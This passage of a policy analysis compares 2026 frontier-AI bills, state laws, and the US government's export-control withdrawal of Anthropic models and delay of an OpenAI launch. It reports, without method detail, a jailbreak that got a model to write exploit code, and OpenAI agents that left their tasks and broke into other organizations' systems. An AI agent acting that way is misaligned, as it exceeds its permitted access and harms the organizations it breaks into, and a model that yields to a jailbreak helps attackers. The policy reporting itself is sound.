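Braude and his allies spent the next five years changing Parliament's mind. Their best argument was that research could lead to a way to test embryos for inherited diseases before doctors placed them in the womb. Powell's approval of such testing split his supporters. In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32 to 51 percent when the question mentioned eliminating genetic diseases. In April 1990 a London team announced the first pregnancies after such a test, five days before the Commons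 voted.

The government had meanwhile consulted the public on a statutory licensing body, and 70 percent of responses supported the Warnock model. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in November 1990. The Act made it a crime to create or use an embryo outside the body without a license, and breaking the license conditions could bring up to ten years in prison. Cave (2023), in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*, notes that the authority the Act created has survived several proposals to abolish or merge it.

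### When voluntary rules lead to a law

British embryo researchers and American geneticists both adopted voluntary rules partly to keep politicians out of their laboratories. The British came to support a licensing law because a ban was close. It had won a large majority in the Commons, and a statutory license would make their work legal as well as regulated. American geneticists faced a local moratorium and a commission they disliked, but by 1978 Cambridge had accepted the NIH rules and Kennedy had given up. With those threats mostly gone, a federal law offered them little.

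Britain's voluntary authority inspected laboratories and granted licenses, so Parliament could turn an existing practice into law, much as it had done with the voluntary drug committee in 1968. The NIH committee, by contrast, mostly advised a grant-making agency whose leaders did not want to become regulators. An AI accord that had outsiders examine each model before release would be easier to turn into a licensing law than one that had companies publish their own plans.

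NIH's guidelines could replace a law partly because the government paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money. Frontier AI companies raise most of their money privately, so voluntary rules for them would be weaker unless the government has some other leverage. The guidelines also lasted because the feared harm never happened. If a voluntary AI scheme fails as visibly as the check that Harris got around, Congress may quickly write part of it into law, probably starting with the part that failed.

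## Bills and laws on frontier AI, and how close each comes to a license

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and members of Congress have written bills that go further. None of the state laws requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. The main federal bills would not require permission either, but some would let an official block a release or shut down a model already in use.

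### Testing without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, S. 2938, in September 2025, two years after they published their licensing framework. It covers every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of the company's revenue. Developers would have to take part in a testing program run by the Energy Department and hand over the materials it requested, which could include code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not legally release its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day it broke the rule.

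Calder, the imaginary company that wants to release a model on June 1, would have to let the department test the model, but the model would not have to pass. If the tests showed that it could help someone build a biological weapon, officials would need another legal power to stop the release, or would have to persuade Calder to wait.

In practice the department might have more control than that. Calder could not release the model while it owed the department materials, so officials worried by the results could keep asking for more, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. But the department would be in a weak position if it had to rely on paperwork to stop a dangerous model, and Calder could challenge the delay in court.

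The sponsors seem to have meant the testing as a step toward stronger regulation. Within about a year, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including possible licensing requirements. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which would create one of Kingdon's scheduled windows. The bill leaves state laws in place, so companies would get nothing in return for the testing.

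### From a discussion draft to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It covered much besides frontier models, including AI lessons in schools and liquid cooling for computers. Its rules for frontier developers applied to companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue, with the heaviest duties on those above $500 million.

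Most of those rules came from the states, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank. Developers would publish safety plans and reports on new models. They would report serious incidents within 15 days to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models. Government testing would stay voluntary. The largest developers would need a review every six months by an independent verification organization, a private inspector with a federal license.

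Attorneys general could ask a court to order a company to comply, but the draft had no section on emergency orders to stop a model. Roll Call reported that one safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the sponsors turned the frontier rules into a separate bill in July. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

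The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI, while a "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Because a company must meet both tests, one that spent $5 billion on a model and sold nothing would have only the lightest duties.

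If Calder is very large, it must file a statement with a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, listing its offices, main owners and contacts, and pay a fee. Without a current statement, it may not develop, release or operate a frontier model. This is strictly registration, because the bill gives the under secretary no grounds for rejecting a complete filing because the model looks dangerous. The fine for not filing is $10,000 a day, which is small for a company of this size, but the attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the rule.

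Calder must also publish a safety plan and hire an auditor each year to check that it follows the plan. By June 1 it must publish a report on the new model, including the results of its risk assessments. It can then release the model the same day, because the bill has no waiting period.

The bill's most unusual requirement is a review by the verifier at least every six months, covering Calder's internal use of its models as well as its products. The verifier judges whether Calder has reduced the risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, through certain causes, such as help with a weapon or a model escaping human control. The verifier's test resembles the one for pesticides, except that Calder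 can keep selling its model while it argues with the verifier.

If the verifier finds a weakness, Calder has 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the verifier then has a week to judge whether the plan is enough. The bill leaves the rules on when a correction becomes mandatory to later regulations.

The bill therefore licenses only the verifiers. To get a license, an organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It can lose the license if a model it verified turns out to be too risky, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a good reason to report weaknesses. The threat of lawsuits would give them much less reason, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from nearly all claims over a catastrophe.

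### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

A verifier that sees an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. Based on the referral or other evidence, the secretary can suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model, including one from a small developer.

The secretary would normally start with a provisional order, after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an urgent case, the secretary can issue the order first. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, where the secretary has to show adequate evidence. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by finding again that the danger is imminent. One provisional order and one final order could keep a model off the market for up to 135 days.

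A company that defies an order faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so willfully faces up to ten years in prison. The order also covers modified versions of the model and models trained largely on its outputs, so Calder could not escape it by making a close copy. A federal court in Washington can review a final order, but it can hear only constitutional claims against a provisional one.

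This is a power to object in an emergency, and it would be hard to turn into a license. An official who thought a model was probably too dangerous to release could not stop it without showing that a catastrophe was imminent. The section would also be the only way anyone in the government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of such a danger, so the bill would limit informal pressure on companies as well as create a formal power.

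The power to issue emergency orders, the strongest part of the law, would probably take effect first because the bill sets no delay for it. The under secretary would have 180 days to write rules for verifiers, and developers would not need a verifier until a year after the first suitable one received its license. If the president signed the bill on January 1, 2027, that requirement would probably not apply before the middle of 2028.

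The under secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations turned out to be dangerous, the office could not bring it under the law without going back to Congress.

Some supporters of regulation preferred the July bill to the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, praised the July bill's narrower preemption and stronger auditing, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. In November Trahan proposed revisions that would add corrective orders and keep state law as a floor. Corrective orders would move the bill closer to a license because a developer could no longer respond to a bad review with only a letter.

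### Power to block a release

Senate negotiators considered a stronger power in September 2026. Their draft would have created a "duty of care" and let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Stan reported that the government could also have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, and that the company could have challenged the decision in federal court. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, said the subject was catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026).

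Under such a law, Calder could release its model unless the secretary objected, but it would have to produce the evidence itself if the secretary asked for it. The draft would work much like premarket approval if the secretary asked for evidence before every major release, and like an ordinary safety law if the secretary asked only after something had gone wrong.

The result would depend partly on whether the secretary knew about a release in time. Senator Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts who would test the models, which would give the secretary some warning. The negotiators had not published a text when the talks stalled later that month. Newsquawk, relaying a report by the newsletter Punchbowl, said the AI company Anthropic had objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to issue injunctions.

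Senator Mark Warner has proposed an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. If the board could order a delay, it would be running a notification rule like the one in the 1938 drug law, but if it could only read the results and write to the company, it would just give the public some expert advice.

The kill-switch bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran would apply after a model is released. A company that had published its model's weights could not obey a shutdown order from the Department of Homeland Security, because it would no longer control every copy. Such a law would therefore be weakest against open models unless it also restricted the publication of weights.

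Other members of Congress have asked for more. Gold reported that Representative Ro Khanna called for certifying new models and creating a federal agency, which together would come close to premarket approval. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. A House Democrat's draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. On the same day, Senator Maria Cantwell presented a framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Cantwell's ideas may matter more than most because she is preparing to lead the Senate Commerce Committee again after the November elections (Datoc and Sivak, 2026, *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats*).

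### What the states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It uses the 10²⁶ threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety plan and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Calder could release its model on June 1 if it had put the documents on its website by then.

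New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is stricter than California's law in some details. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and large ones must keep a statement of their ownership on file with a state agency. Fines reach $3 million for repeat violations, against $1 million in California. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That was the closest any of the three states came to controlling releases, though the company would have judged the risk first. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill closer to California's law.

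Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also has the 72-hour rule and the ownership filing. From 2028 it will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

The table below runs roughly from the weakest rules to the strongest.

| Law or bill | Who has the main duties | Before release | Who can stop a dangerous model | Largest fines | Effect on state law |
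|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan and a report on the model | No state agency | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | The same, plus an ownership filing | No state agency | $3 million for repeat violations | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | The same as New York, with yearly audits from 2028 | No state agency | $3 million for repeat violations | None |
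| Great American AI Act draft | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a plan and a report; licensed verifiers review the company twice a year | No agency; courts can enforce the rules | $1 million a day | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| Hawley-Blumenthal, S. 2938 | All developers above 10²⁶ operations | Take part in Energy Department testing | Energy Department, if the developer does not cooperate | At least $1 million a day | None |
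| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three sizes | Register and publish a plan and a report; the largest also need a licensed verifier | Commerce secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent | $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Developers of the most capable models | Prove reasonable precautions if asked | The federal government, subject to court review | Not published | Overrides state AI laws |

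California may move closer to a license. Recommendations made there in November 2026 included safety standards set by the state, independent testing of models and a power to shut them down in an emergency. These powers would take California beyond the FRONTIER Act in some respects, but the legislature would first have to pass a bill containing them, and the governor would have to sign it.

### Europe and China

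The European Union has a notification rule without a waiting period. A company must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10²⁵ operations in training. It must then test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

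The Commission does not approve models in advance, but it can demand documents, run its own evaluation and, if the risk is serious, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. This power is broader than the one in the FRONTIER Act because the Commission does not have to show that a catastrophe is imminent. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, equal to 300 days of fines at $1 million a day.

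China comes closer to premarket approval, although it calls the process "filing". Before a company opens a generative AI service to the Chinese public, it usually has to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator. The company tests the service's answers to a large set of questions, many of them about political content, and officials review the results. The service cannot legally open until they accept the filing, so the filing is in effect a license.

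The Chinese rule depends on who will use a service, not on how much computing power went into the model. A company can train a very capable model and use it internally without filing. China has put hundreds of services through this process, which shows that a government can review many AI products before release. But checking answers for forbidden content is much easier than finding out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so the Chinese system is only weak evidence that an American license would work.

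### What preemption is worth

State laws push Congress to act partly by giving it tested text, which is why so much of the June draft resembled SB 53. The FRONTIER Act then shortened the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours, the deadline in New York and Illinois, and added an ownership filing like the one those states require.

State laws also give companies a reason to want a federal law. A company that sells one model nationwide has to follow every state's rules. Sam Altman told Cruz in 2025 that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot override those laws by itself, so a dependable national rule has to come from Congress.

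Republican leaders first tried to preempt state AI laws without giving anything in return. In 2025 they put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Most Republican governors objected. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a milder version, but Blackburn then abandoned it and sided with the Democrats (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. By that November, Republicans were again seeking support for similar language (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

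The vote showed that supporters of preemption would have to make concessions, and they made some in the 2026 drafts. Obernolte and Trahan cut the ban from ten years to three and limited it to state laws that specifically regulate the development of a model. The Future of Privacy Forum expected this to affect the three frontier laws most, but it also saw a problem with laws that cover both development and deployment. A state rule on chatbots, for example, might require a company to change how it trains them, and a court would have to decide whether that rule regulated development.

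The FRONTIER Act has no time limit, but it lists the subjects that states may not regulate: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, and incident reports. States could still protect children, apply their general laws to AI companies, and regulate how people use AI. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

The list covers state requirements that a developer obtain certification, registration or "other approval" connected with catastrophic risk before it trains or releases a model. The bill would therefore probably stop California from creating a license for AI developers, even though it creates no federal one. Its effect on existing state laws is less clear, because it bars states from imposing "new" obligations. Courts would have to decide whether "new" spares existing laws such as SB 53 or covers any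 duty beyond the federal ones.

Supporters of licensing are unlikely to win a license in exchange for overriding the current state laws. The three laws are so similar that a company can meet most of their requirements with one set of documents, and the leading developers were already publishing safety plans before SB 53 required it. A license could delay each of their releases by months, while overriding the laws would save them only a modest amount of work, a much smaller benefit than utilities got for accepting licenses in 1954.

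Companies would concede more for protection from what the states might do next. If California adopts its own standards and a power to shut models down, or if a large state requires approval before release, companies could come to prefer a single federal license. Trahan's plan to keep state law as a floor could lead industry to stop supporting a bill, much as weaker preemption lost the universities' support in 1977. The plan would please people who trust the states more than Congress, but companies would have to follow both federal and state rules, so they would have less reason to accept a strict bill.

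The length of the preemption also matters. If Congress overrode state laws for three years, companies would want it to act again before the preemption expired, and supporters of a license would know the date in advance. By then, supporters could also point to three years of incident reports and reviews. The FRONTIER Act's preemption never expires, so once it passed, companies would face no such deadline, and supporters would have given up their best leverage in return for audits and an emergency power.

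## Federal control of model releases without a licensing law

Congress had passed none of these bills by June 2026, when the Trump administration used export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back a third, which it did. Ten days before the administration acted against Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models.

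### Mythos and the June order

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine.

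Anthropic limited access to the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other partners, and to more than 40 organizations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also discussed the model with US officials. Anthropic chose the model's users itself in April, but by the end of June the government was approving them.

Some officials publicly compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI". *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump was about to sign an order in late May, with AI executives invited to the Oval Office, but called it off after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it overnight. He said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the country's lead over China. The version he signed on June 2 was nearly identical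 but cut the government's early access to a model from up to 90 days to up to 30.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), printed in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials.

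Under this order, Calder, the imaginary company, could decline to take part. If it did take part, the order would not let officials stop the release, even if they disliked the test results. The threshold also concerned only hacking, so the order would not cover a model whose one dangerous skill was helping to build a biological weapon.

Trump included a clause under which nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) took this as confirmation of a voluntary approach, though it also saw mandatory implications in the order. The clause limits only what agencies can do under that section. A separate clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including one that was available to the Commerce Department.

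### Two models withdrawn

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5, meant for the general public, had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

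Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Their method got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued that evening, Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. In later tests, it found that several weaker models already on sale could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to limit what attackers could do.

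On June 26 Lutnick loosened the controls to let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In a post that Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach people the government wants to keep them from.

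Anthropic had made concessions in return. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised government testers computing power for their research and earlier access to its most capable models.

Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw Lutnick's final letter. It recorded Anthropic's agreement to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models and to report malicious activity. Anthropic could sell its models again, but Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

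### What export law allows

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department can do this through a public rule or an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that certain transactions now need a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials have used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The June 12 letter was broader than any previous is-informed letter.

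Lutnick cited two grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that applies when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that this risk had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do.

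The rest of the legal case looks weaker. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also had to treat use of a model through an API as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that are still on its website, the department had concluded that remote access to software is not an export as long as the customer does not receive the underlying technology or code. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's power to remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The regulation on military intelligence names specific countries, while the letter applied to every foreign national.

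Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued the government in Washington on June 23, asking a judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its authority under the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the controls. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, argues that companies need clearer guidelines.

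As a result, no judge decided whether the department had this power, and officials could use the same theory again. Anthropic had said from the start that it would comply and try to restore access. A company in its position has good reason to negotiate, because a lawsuit could easily last longer than the 18 days its models were off the market.

### OpenAI's delayed launch

In late June, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, while the administration built its testing framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

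The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and officials gave feedback, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) describe in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said the government had requested the limits and that it accepted them because this seemed the best path to a broad release within weeks. It also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

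OpenAI's safety policy had not required the delay. In tests on two web browsers' code, the model found flaws but did not build a complete working attack by itself, so it stayed below the level of hacking ability the company calls critical.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, then ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and the company released the model two days later. Altman spoke of a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made many changes during the talks.

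A White House official rejected this description entirely, saying in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. According to the official, any testing or meetings were voluntary.

### A secret framework and a public accord

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time but would not reveal what was in it. At a meeting the next day, it told a handful of companies that it did not plan to publish the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that those companies agreed to the arrangement, and that most of the industry still did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were.

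People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It exempts models whose weights anyone can download, although a review before release would matter most for these models because nobody can recall them afterward. Semafor (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026) reported worries that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

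Objections came from both parties and from outside groups. Democratic senators wrote to the administration on August 3 that a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework" (quoted in MeriTalk). Two days later the Republican senator Jim Banks asked Bessent about federal oversight of unreleased models. In September more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which helped lead the effort, also asked that the framework be developed through an open process.

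On September 29, the day of a dispute over AI on the Senate floor, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

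The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By December 31 each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. There is no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

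An auditor hired under the accord checks a company's safety work, but the published commitments give nobody the power to delay a release. Under the August framework, officials see a model before its public release, and after June, companies knew what the government might do if it objected to one.

### Whether this is licensing

Critics call the result de facto licensing, meaning government control over releases that works like licensing but has no licensing law behind it. The fullest case is in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The center concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but it argues that the administration now sets the standards for new models and decides who gets them early and when everyone else may have them. It considers the controls on Anthropic an implicit threat to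 every other developer and says OpenAI's agreement two weeks later showed that the threat worked.

Conservatives and former officials have made similar complaints. Dean Ball, who once advised Trump on AI, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" as soon as Trump signed the June order.

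Critics mainly worry about favoritism. Before the controls, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Just Security noted that nobody outside the government knew why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, and that some observers suspected retaliation. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it objects that without published criteria, nobody can tell whether the action was legitimate, and a president could clear one company's model and hold back a rival's.

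Several facts support the administration's position. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 without asking permission, and OpenAI would have faced no statutory penalty for launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. The controls covered only two models, both from Anthropic, and Lutnick withdrew them once the risk had changed. Others thought the government was doing too little. Senator Bernie Sanders said the June order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who wants Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, wrote that companies face "zero requirement of federal oversight".

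When the government did nothing, Anthropic could release its model, so this was never premarket approval. When the government objected, Anthropic needed an actual license and got its market back only after making commitments. OpenAI had just watched that happen, and it let officials approve its customers one at a time. "De facto licensing" is a fair description for those two companies in those weeks, though the system was more like a notification rule with a power to block than like the FDA's approval of new drugs.

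The label fits the rest of 2026 less well, because developers of open models are outside the framework and the accord calls for audits. The framework is secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials have used it to delay a later model.

The arrangement also lacks protections that a licensing law would normally include. Even the 1938 drug law set a deadline for the regulator, but nobody has published a deadline or an appeal process for AI models. If Calder received a letter like Anthropic's on June 2, it could sue over the department's legal authority, but it could not show that its model met the department's standard, because none would have been published.

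### What it does to the chance of a law

Informal control could make a law less likely, because officials can say they are already dealing with the danger. Vance encouraged that view in his September speech, and a policy window can close once people accept it. The disputes of June and July also ended before Congress had to act, as both companies had their models on general sale within three weeks.

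The president also has less reason to sign a law because his officials can already act against a model in an afternoon, without explaining themselves in public. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section would take that freedom away, and an administration that likes its current methods might refuse such a bill. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that the White House was considering making the accord binding, so its preference for voluntary arrangements may change.

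The companies most affected, however, have asked for written rules. On the day it received Lutnick's letter, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. When the controls ended, it asked for strong regulation that applied equally to every frontier developer. OpenAI published its own plan, under which Congress would put the main state AI laws into federal law, override the states and strengthen CAISI (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Both companies had filed confidentially to go public, and investors would probably pay less for a company whose best product the government could suddenly block.

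These companies want predictability, which a law could provide without requiring a license. They would gain most from a law that specified when the government could stop a model, what evidence it would need and which court could overrule it. Their support for such a law has limits, though, since Anthropic reportedly objected to the injunction power in the Senate's September draft.

The episode gave members of Congress from both parties a reason to legislate that does not depend on fear of AI. A Democrat who distrusts Trump and a Republican who distrusts the next Democratic president can both want limits on an official's power to switch off a company's product. The Center for American Progress asks for hearings, mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override, along with a temporary power to restrict dangerous models. Obernolte and Trahan moved in that direction between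 June and July by adding the section on emergency orders to their plans. The events at Anthropic and OpenAI may have influenced that change, though the sponsors could have had other reasons.

The reviews also provide some of what a licensing agency would need. CAISI has tested Fable 5's safeguards and GPT-5.6, and the companies have become used to sending engineers to Washington before a launch. Congress could make these reviews compulsory, as a British law did for drug reviews in 1968. The secrecy of the current threshold is an obstacle, because Congress would have to write its own or leave it to the officials who set the secret one.

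A court could change the administration's position faster than any of this. If the Commerce Department sends another such letter and the company or one of its customers sues and keeps the case going, a judge may rule that access through an API is not an export. The administration would then lose its main way of forcing a company to withdraw a model, and would have to ask Congress for a new one. A ruling for the government would give the White House less reason to want a law and the companies more. Legion's case could have led to either ruling, but it ended when the controls did.

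## The AI warnings of 2026 and the response of Congress

The government's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models ended in early July, before Congress had to vote on anything. AI returned to the headlines in September, when people who build the models began to warn the public about them. Within days, senators from both parties revived old bills and drafted new ones. Three weeks after the first warning, the main Senate talks had stalled and the House had left for recess.

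The year's events look alarming when listed together, but none met Birkland's definition of a focusing event, a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and officials learn of at about the same time.

### Break-ins by AI agents

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, for example by visiting websites and running programs. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had gone far outside their tasks and broken into others' systems. Fortune reported that by October 16 the company had published 19 cases of misbehavior of various kinds, most of them from May or June.

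In early September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into an OpenAI system that had hacked into another AI company on its own, according to the Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). He and Senator Richard Blumenthal then wrote to congressional leaders that such break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do, as Solender reported.

The break-ins were unusual, and they suggested that greater harm could follow, since the same behavior inside a hospital or a power company could hurt people. Most of the 19 cases were months old when the public read about them, and OpenAI, whose agents had caused them, wrote the first account. Even supporters of regulation repeated part of that account. When Senator Andy Kim spoke for a safety bill on September 29, he mentioned both the incidents and the steps some companies had taken in response, according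 to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

The known victims of the break-ins were mostly organizations. A senator could have called a security engineer to testify, but there was nobody like Maisie Nidiffer, whose letter about her daughter changed the coverage of the 1937 drug deaths.

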